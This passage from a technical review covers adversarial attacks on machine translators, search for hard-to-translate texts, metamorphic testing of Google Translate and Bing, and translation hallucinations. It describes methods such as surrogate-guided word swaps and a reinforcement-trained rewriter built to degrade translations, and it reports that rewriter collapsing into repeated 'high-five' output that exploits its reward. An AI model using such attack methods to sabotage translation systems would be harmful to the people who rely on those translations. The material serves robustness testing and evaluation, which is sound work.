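The general method starts with 50 texts and the target system's outputs for them. A language model turns each text and its output into a vector, and a clustering program sorts the vectors into three groups. A surrogate model learns to predict a text's group from the text alone. To attack a sentence, the method finds the group whose texts are most distant from it in meaning, then deletes each word in turn to see which deletions push the surrogate's prediction furthest towards that group.

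Starting with the most influential word, the program tries synonyms and keeps the one that shifts the prediction most. It stops when the surrogate predicts a different group or when the similarity to the seed text, measured by comparing sentence vectors, has fallen to 0.94. It sends the sentence to the real translator only after this search ends. A second version of the attack sends the five best candidates.

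The table shows the relative drop in BLEU. The other three methods are earlier attacks that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison, including PROTES, a black-box method from 2023.

| Attack | Queries per text | Similarity | French: Google | French: Alibaba | French: Baidu | Chinese: Google | Chinese: Alibaba | Chinese: Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTES | 35–57 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
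| TransFool | 8–18 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Morpheus | 4–6 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Wang and colleagues, one candidate | 1 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Wang and colleagues, five candidates | 5 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The new attack's largest drops were 0.64 in BLEU and 0.62 in chrF, both on Alibaba's Chinese. These figures are the total drops, although Wang and colleagues' summary presents them as improvements on earlier attacks. The new attack's biggest lead over the best earlier attack is 0.11, on Alibaba's French, and PROTES did more damage on Baidu's Chinese. The new attack's main advantages are that it needs few queries and stays closer to the seed text than PROTES does. Its highest similarity, 0.881, comes from the one-candidate version on Alibaba's French,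 where BLEU fell by 0.41, so the headline figures for damage and similarity come from different tests.

The similarity limit of 0.94 is also not strict. The program stops only after a change crosses the limit, and it keeps that change, so the final sentence can score below 0.94. For the translators, average similarity was between 0.86 and 0.88. Even a high score does not guarantee that the meaning is the same.

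### What does a drop of 0.64 mean?

BLEU can fall a lot even when the translation is still correct, as in this invented example. The English sentence is "The firm will close its office in May", and the translator scores 100 by exactly matching the reference, "L'entreprise fermera son bureau en mai." The attack then replaces "firm" with "company" and "close" with "shut", and the translator writes "La société va fermer son bureau en mai."

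The new translation is correct. But if the full stop counts as a word, only 5 of its 9 words occur in the reference, along with 4 of its 8 two-word sequences, 3 of 7 three-word sequences and 2 of 6 four-word sequences. BLEU combines the four shares by multiplying them and taking the fourth root:

(5/9 × 4/8 × 3/7 × 2/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.45

The score has fallen from 100 to 45, a relative drop of 0.55, even though the output contains no error. Wang and colleagues measured a drop only slightly larger, 0.57, with one candidate on Alibaba's and Baidu's Chinese translations. chrF has the same weakness, though it gives some credit for the characters that "fermer" and "fermera" share.

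This doesn't mean that the services made no mistakes. Wang and colleagues report neither human ratings of the translations nor the drop that randomly chosen synonyms would have caused, so we can't tell how much of the loss was harmless. The differences between the services are better evidence. With five candidates, Google's French lost 0.27, while Alibaba's lost 0.49 and Baidu's 0.46. If harmless rewording had caused all the damage, one would expect the three to lose similar amounts. (The attack trains its surrogate on the target's own outputs, so the services did not all receive the same sentences.)

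To count actual faults, a tester should judge the new translation against the altered sentence, using a bilingual rater or a quality-estimation metric. A control group of sentences with words swapped for random synonyms would show what the search contributes.

### Rewriting sentences to make them harder

Searching for text that breaks translations can also help developers compare leading translation systems, which now do so well on standard test collections that their scores barely differ. Harder text would show the differences between them. Two methods from 2026 turn existing test sentences into harder ones.

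*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) presents Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), which takes its gradients from Sentinel rather than from a translator. Sentinel is a model that predicts from the source text alone how good its translations are likely to be. ATO keeps 50 versions of a text at a time. In each round, it uses the gradients to shortlist 200 replacements, tries 64 changes to each version, and keeps the best results along with a few random ones. This beam search can find combinations of changes that would be missed by a greedy search, which keeps only the single best change at each step. The search score also penalises ungrammatical text.

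The stronger version of ATO first puts in any English word fragments that lower Sentinel's prediction, which usually produces gibberish. It then replaces fragments over 40 rounds to make the text as probable as possible according to a language model. One seed text was "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." The first phase turned it into a string beginning "bone sensitive shopping duo", and the second turned that into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

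The test used 200 seed texts, five target languages and three translators. Word changes chosen by search lowered the average xCOMET score from 0.93 to 0.82. A paraphrasing program lowered it to 0.88, and an LLM told to replace two words with harder ones lowered it to 0.86. Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model than NLLB, was only slightly less affected by the search, with a drop of 0.11 compared with 0.13.

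In a control experiment, replacing two words in each text with random common words lowered the average for the same translators and languages to about 0.75, further than ATO did. The search is therefore worth running only if the texts it produces are readable, and the human ratings below suggest that many were not.

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a model to rewrite sentences instead of running a new search for each one. They started with Llama 3.1, an open LLM with 8 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that a program rewards highly. The model wrote several versions of each sentence. Two small dedicated translators, a version of NLLB and one from the Helsinki OPUS-MT project, translated them into Italian, and CometKiwi, a COMET model that needs no reference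 translation, scored the translations. Training then favoured the versions with above-average rewards.

The rewriter lowered the average COMET score on the WMT25 test sentences from 0.63 to 0.48. When Llama rewrote them with the same instructions but no training, the score was 0.64, so asking for harder sentences was not enough. On WMT24, the rewriter lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.54. This result is more convincing because the rewriter had trained on the WMT25 sentences but had not seen those from WMT24.

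Zogaj and colleagues also trained a rewriter using Sentinel's predictions as the reward. Sentinel predicted worse translations for the rewritten texts, as intended, but the COMET score rose slightly, to 0.66. Translation systems therefore do not always fail on texts that a model predicts to be difficult.

### The collapse into "high-five"

The rewriter became less useful when Zogaj and colleagues trained it for too long. After 2,000 steps, it changed "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool. Cheers to that!" to "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked. Raise a glass to that!" After 3,000 steps, its output for the same sentence was only "high-five", repeated. By step 3,500, the word pair "high high" occurred 1,965 times in the rewritten test set.

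These outputs had the lowest COMET scores. The repeated "high-five" scored 0.30 with NLLB and 0.23 with Helsinki, so selecting by score alone would have picked the worst version of the rewriter. Zogaj and colleagues chose the version from step 2,000 after also checking grammar, naturalness, length and how often word pairs were repeated.

### What human raters found

Both teams asked people to rate the English texts and NLLB's translations of them. ATO's 13 raters saw 25 seed texts in several versions and used scales from 1 to 5. Zogaj and colleagues used 50 seed texts and had ten native German speakers rate texts and German translations on scales from 1 to 100. The ATO figures in the table are for the stronger version of ATO.

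| Measure | ATO: seed text | ATO: altered text | Rewriter: seed text | Rewriter: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic score of the translation | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Human rating: grammar | 4.0 | 2.4 | 69.8 | 67.1 |
| Human rating: plausible or natural | 4.4 | 2.8 | 67.1 | 60.0 |
| Human rating: translation quality | 3.8 | 3.4 | 56.5 | 41.3 |

For ATO, the loss in English quality is much larger than the loss in translation quality. The translation ratings of 3.8 and 3.4 each have a margin of error of about 0.3, so their ranges overlap. The human ratings are therefore only weak evidence that ATO's texts are harder to translate, but strong evidence that they are less natural.

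The rewriter did better, lowering translation quality by 15 points while grammar fell by less than 3 and naturalness by 7. Zogaj and colleagues found no significant correlation between the fluency of the rewrites and the quality of their translations, which makes it less likely that clumsy English alone explains the result. The German ratings show that the difficulty is not specific to Italian, the only target language used in training. But neither the automatic scores nor the ratings cover a modern LLM translator.

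### Hard text or unstable translator?

Neither method meets the earlier meaning criterion, which requires the output to lose more meaning than the source does. ATO's relative drop in xCOMET averages 0.12, so it would need a source similarity above 0.88 to succeed. The sentence about Marta is a new sentence that shares little more than "at" and "today" with the one about the Iraq Study Group, so its translation should be different too.

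Zogaj and colleagues' reward accounts for meaning only through a threshold. A rewrite gains 0.5 points if its similarity to the seed text is at least 0.70 and loses 0.5 otherwise. The reward multiplies this by 0.8, so falling below the threshold lowers the total by 0.8 points. The main part of the reward is five times the fall in the COMET score, up to a limit. Other things being equal, a rewrite that gives up the original meaning therefore scores higher if it lowers COMET by more than a further 0.16, since 5 × 0.16 = 0.8.

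Above the similarity threshold, a faithful rewrite gets no more reward than a loose one. Zogaj and colleagues had tried a reward that kept rising with similarity, but the model then made only minimal edits and collapsed earlier. In one of their examples, an article accuses Meghan of trying to "flog poshness to the little people", and the rewrite changes the accusation to "slumming it with the common folk".

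Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, draw the same distinction between adversarial examples, which make a model fail through a small change to an otherwise easy text, and difficult texts, which are hard in themselves, perhaps for people too. Their method, MT-breaker, produces difficult texts. An LLM receives a sentence and its machine translation, rewrites the sentence to cause more errors, receives the new translation and tries again, up to ten times. MT-breaker then selects the version whose translation has the worst quality-estimation score.

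Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators translate 100 of the texts into Czech and German to find out whether the texts were hard only for machines. Other professionals rated these translations hardly better than those by Gemini 2.5, the model that MT-breaker had targeted. The raters also judged that some of the texts the LLM had invented without a seed text were untranslatable, so a low score on those texts is not evidence of a fault that a developer could fix.

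Difficult texts can still reveal faults if the tester compares the translation with the new text rather than the old one. In one of ATO's examples, NLLB's Spanish translation of an intelligible passage about a fight at a theme park leaves out the whole first sentence, which the model had translated correctly in the unaltered version. This omission is serious regardless of the seed text. In another example, "A sorry investment" became an investment that "initially seemed like a failure", which adds a claim that is not in the source.

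Texts made to defeat one system also put it at an unfair disadvantage in comparisons with others. When MT-breaker wrote texts from scratch to defeat Google Translate, Google Translate's average quality score was 45 out of 100, while Gemini 2.5 scored 70 on the same texts. On ordinary seed texts, they scored 86 and 89 respectively. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a separate search against each system and comparing how badly each one fails on the texts made to defeat it.

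Testers can do a similar search by hand. Zouhar and colleagues watched seven translation specialists look for weaknesses in a machine translation system. All seven at some point took text from the internet and edited it, and several began with idioms. After finding a small error, six changed the same input to try to cause a larger one instead of starting again. The specialists gave up on an unproductive idea after one to ten attempts.

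### Finding hard texts on the web

Instead of changing words, which can alter the meaning, a tester can look for existing text that systems translate badly. Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*. They used an LLM to list about 3,200 topics and a search engine to find short English texts on each. Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 translated the texts into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian, and an LLM judge scored the translations. They measured difficulty as 100 minus the average score.

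Testing every topic thoroughly would have taken a lot of resources. The program therefore chose at random between trying a new topic and taking another text from the hardest topic so far, and it limited the number of texts per topic. It found topics nearly as hard as the hardest available, using about 6% of the resources of a full search.

The five hardest topics all concerned law. The difference between a prison and a jail was the hardest, with a difficulty of 39.5, followed by leasehold estates with 29.6. Transcribed speech, the hardest part of the WMT25 test collection, reached only 17.3, although its texts were about five times as long. A fluent translator can easily make mistakes on these legal topics. German, for example, commonly uses "Gefängnis" for both a prison and a jail, so a translated sentence explaining the difference can contrast the word with itself.

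Xu and colleagues then had an LLM label the errors in the translations of 250 hard texts.

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Terminology | 47.7% |
| Accuracy | 42.3% |
| Style | 5.1% |
| Fluency | 4.9% |

Most of the terminology errors were words that did not suit the context. Omissions, which count as accuracy errors, made up 5.6% of the total. A machine assigned the labels, and the texts were chosen as the hardest, so the shares do not describe ordinary use, but they do suggest where a tester should look. Checking the output only for clumsy phrasing would miss about 90% of these errors, since a fluent sentence can contain a wrong legal term.

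In the same work, when Xu and colleagues guided the search with the metric MetricX alone, difficulty according to MetricX rose from 3.6 to 20.1, but difficulty according to the LLM judge fell from 8.0 to 5.7. The search had found texts on which the metric was unreliable rather than texts on which the translators failed. When the search was guided by the average of the two scores, both rose, to 15.3 and 18.0. Every search in this section could have the same problem, so a tester should search with one score and check the result with another, or combine scores from different kinds of model.

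### Training on the attacks

The standard fix is again adversarial training. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) used gradients during training to choose damaging word replacements in the source. They also altered the target words that the decoder receives as input during training, which prepares it for its own mistakes. The trained models handled noisy text better. On ordinary text, they scored higher than a standard model, by 2.8 BLEU points from Chinese to English and 1.6 from English to German.

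Tan and colleagues, who built Morpheus, reported that one extra round of training on sentences with changed inflections made models clearly more robust without lowering their scores on unaltered text. Michel and colleagues found the same for attacks that preserve meaning.

That condition matters because adversarial training keeps the translation of the seed text. If the attack replaces "boiler" with "furnace", the old translation is wrong for the new sentence, and training on the pair teaches the model to mistranslate "furnace". From ATO's sentence about Marta, the model would learn to translate an insult at a market as the publication of a report. Texts from ATO, the trained rewriter or MT-breaker therefore need new translations before a developer can train on them. Professional translators charge for this work, and Zouhar and colleagues' results suggest that even their translations of the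 hardest texts will be poor.

The newer work has not yet shown that such training helps. Zouhar and colleagues propose using their texts to improve the model that failed on them, and Xu and colleagues leave training on hard web texts to future research, but neither group reports retraining a translation model.

Wang and colleagues tested two defences that need no retraining, but only on emotion classification. Having GPT-4o paraphrase each text first cut the success rate of their one-candidate attack from 41% to 21% against GPT-4o and from 50% to 36% against GPT-4.1. Warning the model in the prompt that the text might be adversarial reduced the rates less, to 34% and 46%. Paraphrasing is riskier before translation than before classification, because a paraphrase can keep the emotion of a sentence but lose a legal term, which the system then cannot translate correctly.

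After retraining a model, a developer should rerun the search as well as retest the sentences that broke the old version. Those sentences target the old model's weaknesses, and the new model may fail on different sentences.

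## Testing Google Translate and Bing without reference translations

A tester can find translation errors without reference translations by comparing a translator's outputs for related inputs. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers tried four ways of doing this on Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator, and found thousands of mistranslated sentences. However, 20% to 45% of the reported errors were false alarms, and most of the errors were in sentences that a program had generated.

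Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 40° can still test a program that computes sines by running it on 40° and 140°, which have the same sine. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, though both could be wrong even if they agree.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes metamorphic relations as "necessary", meaning that they hold for every correct program. That is true for programs that compute sines, but in translation the relations hold only most of the time, because a sentence can have several correct translations. This causes many of the false alarms.

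The simplest relation is that a small typing error should not change the translation. *Metamorphic Robustness Testing of Google Translate* (Lee, Zhou and Tse, 2020) compared translations of clean text with translations of text containing several kinds of minor typo, and reported a lack of robustness. The four methods below use correctly spelt sentences, so they test for faults that even a careful writer would meet.

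### Four relations

Structure-invariant testing, introduced by He, Meister and Su (2019) in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, is based on the idea that similar sentences should get similarly structured translations. Their program hides one noun or adjective at a time and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill such gaps, to suggest replacements. Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and was still correct when "cute" replaced "smart". When "tall" replaced it, the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall."

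To detect this automatically, a parser labels the grammatical relations in each translation, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. The program then compares how often each type of relation occurs:

distance = sum, over all types of relation, of |count in one translation − count in the other|

Suppose one translation has one subject, two objects and three modifiers, while the other has two subjects, one object and no modifiers. The distance is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The program would flag this pair because 5 is above 4, the threshold He and colleagues usually used.

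PatInv uses the opposite relation, that sentences with different meanings should not get the same translation. Gupta, He and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, also use BERT to replace a word, but discard synonyms. One news sentence described the situation at the US southern border as "a near system wide meltdown". The program changed "meltdown" to "development", and Google gave both sentences the same Hindi translation, in which the situation is "a nearby system". PatInv only has to check whether the two translations are identical. A second version deletes a word or phrase instead of replacing it.

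A phrase should also get the same translation on its own as inside a longer text. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2021) presents Purity, a program that extracts noun phrases from a sentence and translates them separately. It then counts the words in the phrase's translation that are missing from the translation of the longer text, treating each Chinese character as a word. In one example, the separate translation of "chummy bilateral talks" included the two Chinese characters for "chummy". Both were missing from the translation of the longer text, so the count was 2 and the test had found an omission.

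Syntactic tree pruning assumes that cutting a sentence down to its core should not change how the core is translated. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning*, use a parser to separate the essential words from the rest, then remove the rest step by step. One of their original sentences was "A similarly affecting scene comes a little later in the movie." Google translated "affecting" with a Chinese word for "influence", although here it means "moving". When "similarly" was removed, Google translated "affecting" correctly. The program detected words in the shorter sentence's translation that were missing from the longer one's.

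Replacing words would not have revealed this error. When Zhang and colleagues changed "comes" to "occurs" or "movie" to "film", Google Translate repeated the wrong word, so the translations were consistent.

### What the studies found

The first three studies used the same 200 English sentences from CNN articles on politics and business. Zhang and colleagues added 1,000 sentences from four news organisations. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which people found at least one wrong translation.

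| Method | Seed sentences | Target language | What was counted | Google | Bing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-invariant testing | 200 | Chinese | Seed sentences that led to a confirmed error | 64 | 70 | 69.5% and 70% |
| PatInv | 200 | Hindi and Chinese | Wrong translations | 308 | 223 | 56.6% on average |
| Purity | 200 | Chinese | Wrong translations | 123 | 142 | 79.3% and 78.3% |
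| Syntactic tree pruning | 1,200 | Chinese | Wrong translations | 5,073 | 5,100 | 64.5% and 65.4% |

These counts are not directly comparable. Structure-invariant testing counts each seed sentence at most once, so its maximum is 200. The other three count every distinct wrong translation, including translations of sentences the program generated. PatInv's totals also cover two languages. In Chinese alone, it found 213 wrong translations by Google and 218 by Bing.

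The methods also translated very different amounts of text. From the same 200 sentences, structure-invariant testing produced about 4,000 sentences and PatInv about 24,000, while Purity compared 620 pairs. The services changed between tests too. When He and colleagues reran structure-invariant testing for the Purity study, its precision on Google was 65%, and they attribute the difference from the original result to updates to the translators.

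Zhang and colleagues compare the methods more fairly by running them all on the same sentences. They included two methods that can also repair translations, TransRepair and isotopic replacement, both described below. For PatInv, they used the version that replaces words. The table gives the results for Google Translate, with percentages calculated from their counts.

| Method | Wrong translations found from the original 200 sentences | Precision on these 200 | Precision on the 1,000 new sentences |
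|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-invariant testing | 126 | 79% | 45% |
| PatInv | 155 | 75% | 57% |
| Purity | 113 | 73% | 37% |
| Syntactic tree pruning | 789 | 85% | 63% |
| TransRepair | 160 | 79% | 51% |
| Isotopic replacement | 309 | 67% | 60% |

Tree pruning found the most errors, partly because it produces so many shortened sentences. Every method was less precise on the new sentences than in the original studies, and Purity, which had been the most precise, was now the least. A team therefore can't count on getting the published precision on its own text.

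The 200 older seed sentences may have had worse translations than the 1,000 new ones. Tree pruning caught errors in the translations of 129 seed sentences, which Zhang and colleagues estimate is about 80% of the faulty ones. This implies that about 160 of the 200 seed translations were faulty, or 80%. The same calculation gives a fault rate of about 67% for the new sentences.

These figures also make precision harder to interpret. A flagged pair counts as a success if either translation is wrong. If two thirds of the seed translations contain an error, randomly chosen pairs of a seed sentence and its variant could score about as well as the flagged pairs. To find out whether flagged pairs are more likely to contain errors, a tester also has to check some pairs that the program did not flag.

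In *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019) evaluated TransRepair by labelling a random sample of 298 sentence pairs. Google had translated 36% of them inconsistently, compared with 81% of the pairs TransRepair flagged. TransRepair was therefore much better than chance at finding inconsistency, although two inconsistent translations can both be acceptable.

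Many of the errors were also in text that nobody would have typed. Of the 5,073 wrong Google translations found with tree pruning, only 604 were of original news sentences. The rest were of shortened versions, some of them ungrammatical, such as "A affecting scene". Developers can still learn from these, but news readers would have seen only the errors in original sentences.

### False alarms and the cost of checking them

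False alarms happen when the generated text is faulty, the comparison is too strict, or the translator does something sensible that the relation does not allow for. These examples come from three of the studies.

| Method | Change or comparison | Why the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-invariant testing | "on the way" became "on the fact" | The new phrase means something else, so its translation has a different structure |
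| PatInv | Threats "aimed at" the heart of democracy became threats "posed at" it | The change hardly affects the meaning, so the same translation is acceptable |
| PatInv, deleting a word | "crucially important" became "crucially" | Google guessed the missing word and restored "important" |
| Purity | "other parts of the world", in a longer and a shorter phrase | Bing used two different Chinese words for "parts", both correct |
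| Purity | "foreign makers thanks", cut from "foreign makers thanks to lower manufacturing costs" | The parser had cut the phrase in the wrong place |

Different correct translations of the same phrase caused most of Purity's false alarms. A list of acceptable alternatives would help, as He and colleagues suggest, but someone would have to compile it.

A tester can also raise the threshold so the program flags only larger differences. The next table shows the effect for tree pruning on Google Translate. I added up the totals from Zhang and colleagues' results for each news category. (Their text gives 2,140 erroneous pairs at the lowest threshold, but the categories add up to 21,408.) The last column assumes one person needs one minute per pair.

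| Flag a pair if the shorter sentence's translation has | Flagged pairs | With a real error | False alarms | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0 new words | 33,205 | 21,408 | 11,797 | 553 hours |
| More than 6 new words | 1,558 | 1,261 | 297 | 26 hours |
| More than 12 new words | 52 | 50 | 2 | Under an hour |

At the lowest threshold, one person would need about 14 working weeks to review the pairs, including five weeks on false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had 20 graduate students do the review, with two assigned to each pair. Many pairs repeat the same error. The 33,205 pairs yielded 5,073 distinct wrong translations, or one for every 6.5 pairs reviewed. Isotopic replacement had similar precision but required reviewing only about 1.5 pairs for each wrong translation, so precision alone is a poor guide to the workload. Grouping the pairs by seed sentence would reduce some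 of the repeated work.

A higher threshold hides small omissions. He and colleagues suggest a threshold of 2 for practical use of Purity, which raised its precision to 94%. But the program flags only distances above the threshold, so it would no longer report the missing "chummy", whose distance is exactly 2. A missing "not" can go unreported for the same reason. For medical or legal text, a low threshold on a small sample is probably better than a high threshold on a large one.

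PatInv checks only whether two translations are identical, so it has no distance threshold to adjust. Gupta and colleagues instead filtered out altered sentences whose vectors were very close to the original's. With the strictest filtering, all 28 remaining alarms were correct, but the method had found 452 correct ones without this filter.

### The errors behind the alarms

Dropped words and wrong word senses were common, and the translations were often fluent enough to mislead a reader. The examples below come from the studies of structure-invariant testing and tree pruning. All are translations from English into Chinese except the zoo's rule, which was translated from German into English.

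| Source | Meaning of the translation | Translator |
|---|---|---|
| A zoo admits children free on their birthday | The zoo always admits children free | Google |
| A man pleaded guilty to lying to Congress | He pleaded guilty to lying | Bing |
| Parents can borrow as much as they need | Parents can borrow | Google |
| Images from a perfume campaign | Images from an election campaign | Google |
| The South is a hub for car makers | South Korea is a hub for car makers | Bing |
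| Elite universities admit more poorer students than elite private schools do | Elite universities concede that there are more such students | Google |

In a case described by He and colleagues, a father relied on the translation of the zoo's rule, and the zoo refused his 14-year-old son free entry. The father could not have noticed the omission because the English sentence was complete and made sense.

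Other errors kept all the words but changed how they fit together. One sentence compared Latino students at the University of California with those at community colleges. In Google's translation, both groups were at community colleges, so the comparison no longer made sense.

The mix of errors found depends on the test as well as the translator. Omissions made up 41% of the errors that tree pruning found in Google's output, and mistranslated words 27%. With Purity, the figures were 19% and 47%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pruning exposes omissions because removing words has a visible effect on the translation. A developer who ran only one of the tests could therefore misjudge which fault to fix first.

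The methods also found mostly different errors. Structure-invariant testing and TransRepair together found only 18 of the 213 wrong Chinese translations by Google that PatInv found. This is a good reason to use several relations, even if one finds many more errors than the others.

A relation can expose an error only if the program tries the right change. Gupta and colleagues recount how the Norwegian team at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea wanted 1,500 eggs, but Google's Korean translation asked for 15,000. PatInv could have caught this by changing "1500" to "15000" and detecting that the translation stayed the same, but BERT might not suggest that number. A program that compares the numbers in the source and the output would be more reliable here.

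### Repairing translations from their variants

TransRepair can improve a translation without changing the model, because a translator may get a slightly different sentence right. Sun and colleagues found that Google's Chinese translation of "Men do good research in computer science" meant that men do "very good" research. When "Men" was replaced with "Women", the translation meant only that women do "a lot of" research.

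Starting from the sentence about women, a repair would go through these steps:

1. Make variants by replacing single words with similar ones, such as "women" with "men". Sun and colleagues used 16 variants.
2. Translate them all and compare each translation with every other. Rank the translations by their average similarity to the rest. Suppose the sentence about men comes first, because most of the variants also have "very good".
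3. Use a word-alignment program, which matches source words with their translations, to find the Chinese for "men" in this translation and for "women" in the original one.
4. Put the Chinese for "women" in place of "men". The result now says that women do very good research.

If the swap changes the grammatical structure or puts a word where a number should be, the program rejects the result and tries the next variant. The program keeps the original translation if it ranks highest. When the translator also returns probabilities, the program can rank the variants by those instead. On a research model, ranking by probabilities raised the share of inconsistencies repaired from about 20% to 30%. On Google Translate, which returns no probabilities, the program repaired 28% of inconsistencies.

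Two of the researchers, Sun and Zhang, then judged the repaired translations themselves. For Google, the program had changed 39 pairs, each made up of an original sentence and a variant. Sun and Zhang rated the results as follows.

| What they judged | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the 39 pairs | 33 | 4 | 2 |
| Quality of the 39 original sentences' translations | 10 | 23 | 6 |
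| Quality of the 39 variants' translations | 12 | 25 | 2 |

Averaged over Google and the research model, the repair improved consistency in 87% of cases, while quality improved in 27% and got worse in 8%. The second row matters most to users because it covers the original sentences, which are the ones they typed. The repair improved ten of those translations and made six worse, which is weak support for running it on a live service. Independent raters might also have judged the repairs less favourably.

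Isotopic replacement, a later extension of TransRepair implemented in a program called CAT, takes more account of context when choosing replacement words. Like TransRepair, it repairs a translation by choosing the most consistent variant and mapping the changed word back. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Google's translation of a sentence about a difficult "path" for central banks to "tread right now" left out the last three words. Changing "path" to "line" brought them back, so the variant could supply the words missing from the original translation.

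Neither program can repair an error that appears in every variant. Zhang and colleagues replaced other words in one sentence with synonyms, but Google mistranslated "affecting" each time, so the most consistent translation was also wrong. If most variants are wrong, choosing the most consistent one can replace a correct translation with an incorrect one.

A developer with access to the model can train it on corrected translations instead. He and colleagues ran structure-invariant testing on a small translation model of their own, corrected the 105 errors they found and trained the model further on the corrections. It then translated all 105 sentences correctly, and its BLEU score on other text rose by 0.13. In the Purity study, the same approach fixed 40 of 42 errors without a notable change in BLEU. Both studies checked the fixes on the same sentences they had used for training, so the results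 show that the models learnt the corrections, but not that they would avoid similar errors elsewhere. To fix an urgent error, a service can store the correct translation of the sentence and return that.

### Do the relations still work on language models?

These results describe services as they were between about 2019 and 2023, before Google Translate's move to Gemini. Later metamorphic tests of language models have mostly covered other tasks. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a study published in full as *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). The researchers reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. They ran 36 of these relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests, and called the results mixed. The tests covered tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering, so they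 don't show how well the relations work for translation or summarisation.

One of the relations would be easy to adapt. If a sentence describes a one-way relationship between two people, swapping their names should reverse the relationship in the output. For example, the translations of "Anna owes Ben money" and "Ben owes Anna money" should differ in who owes whom. This is stricter than PatInv's test because it specifies how the output should change. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents the open-source tool that implements the 36 relations and lets testers add their own.

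There is fairly recent evidence that the relation for typing errors still exposes faults. Peters and Martins (2024) and Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that misspellings still lowered the quality of language models' translations, though they measured this with references. The errors that Purity and tree pruning are designed to find also still occur. On Xu and colleagues' 2025 collection of hard web texts, Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 still made errors that included omissions and especially wrong terms. Testing phrases in different contexts and shortening sentences are therefore the most promising of the four methods to try again.

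However, the comparisons would need to change. A language model may word the same sentence differently each time, which would cause false alarms in any test that counts words or grammatical relations. PatInv, which flags identical outputs, could instead miss a model that ignores the changed word but randomly rephrases the rest.

Translating the seed text repeatedly also helps to set the threshold. If the repeated translations differ by up to four words, a difference of three words after a perturbation is no evidence of a fault, and the threshold should be at least four. An LLM judge could look for smaller errors by checking whether the difference affects the meaning. The judge can also make mistakes, so people should check a sample of its decisions, including pairs it passed. Teams comparing two versions of a translator also have to adjust the number of alarms for precision, which may differ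 between the versions.

When a test reveals an error, it may be hard to fix at the source. In ordinary software, a failed test often leads to a faulty line of code, but *From Untestable to Testable* points out that the cause of a language model's error may lie in billions of parameters. A team that uses someone else's model can only change the prompt, filter the outputs or add checks around it.

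## Outputs that do not translate the source: invented text, wrong language, repetition

A translation system sometimes returns text that does not translate the input at all. It may write a fluent sentence about something else, use the wrong language, or repeat one phrase many times. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) found almost no such output in languages with plenty of training text. In languages with little training text, three of the four models they checked averaged rates of 11% to 15%.

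Some newer LLM-based translators also fail in this way. Liu, Ghosh and Jiang (2025) tested one in *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation*. For three of the seven target languages, it gave invalid output for over 70% of sentences, mostly in the wrong language.

### What the failures look like

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) deliberately trained small German–English models on some bad data. One model was given a German sentence saying that only rigorous inspections will reveal a problem. Its output begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and then describes fighting as a privilege. The paper calls this a detached hallucination because the output is fluent but has nothing to do with the source.

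The other sentence says that production reached 30 million pizzas in 1995. The output is about the United States and contains the phrase "has been in the" three times. This is an oscillatory hallucination, a wrong translation that repeats itself.

Definitions of hallucination differ, so published rates are hard to compare. Raunak and colleagues don't count source text copied into the output as a hallucination. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts every failure to follow the instruction to translate, including untranslated text. These definitions don't fit summaries well, because a summary with an invented fact is usually still about the right subject.

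Readers notice the wrong language or a loop at once, but a detached hallucination can pass for a normal translation.

### Why an average score hides them

Suppose a system translates 10,000 sentences, scoring 88 on 9,990 of them and 0 on the other ten, which are hallucinations. Its average is 87.9, only about 0.1 lower than if it had not hallucinated. Good systems ordinarily differ by more than that.

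A standard test collection may not contain a single case. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a rate of about 0.02% from earlier work, or one sentence in 5,000. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n sentences is

(1 − 0.0002)^n

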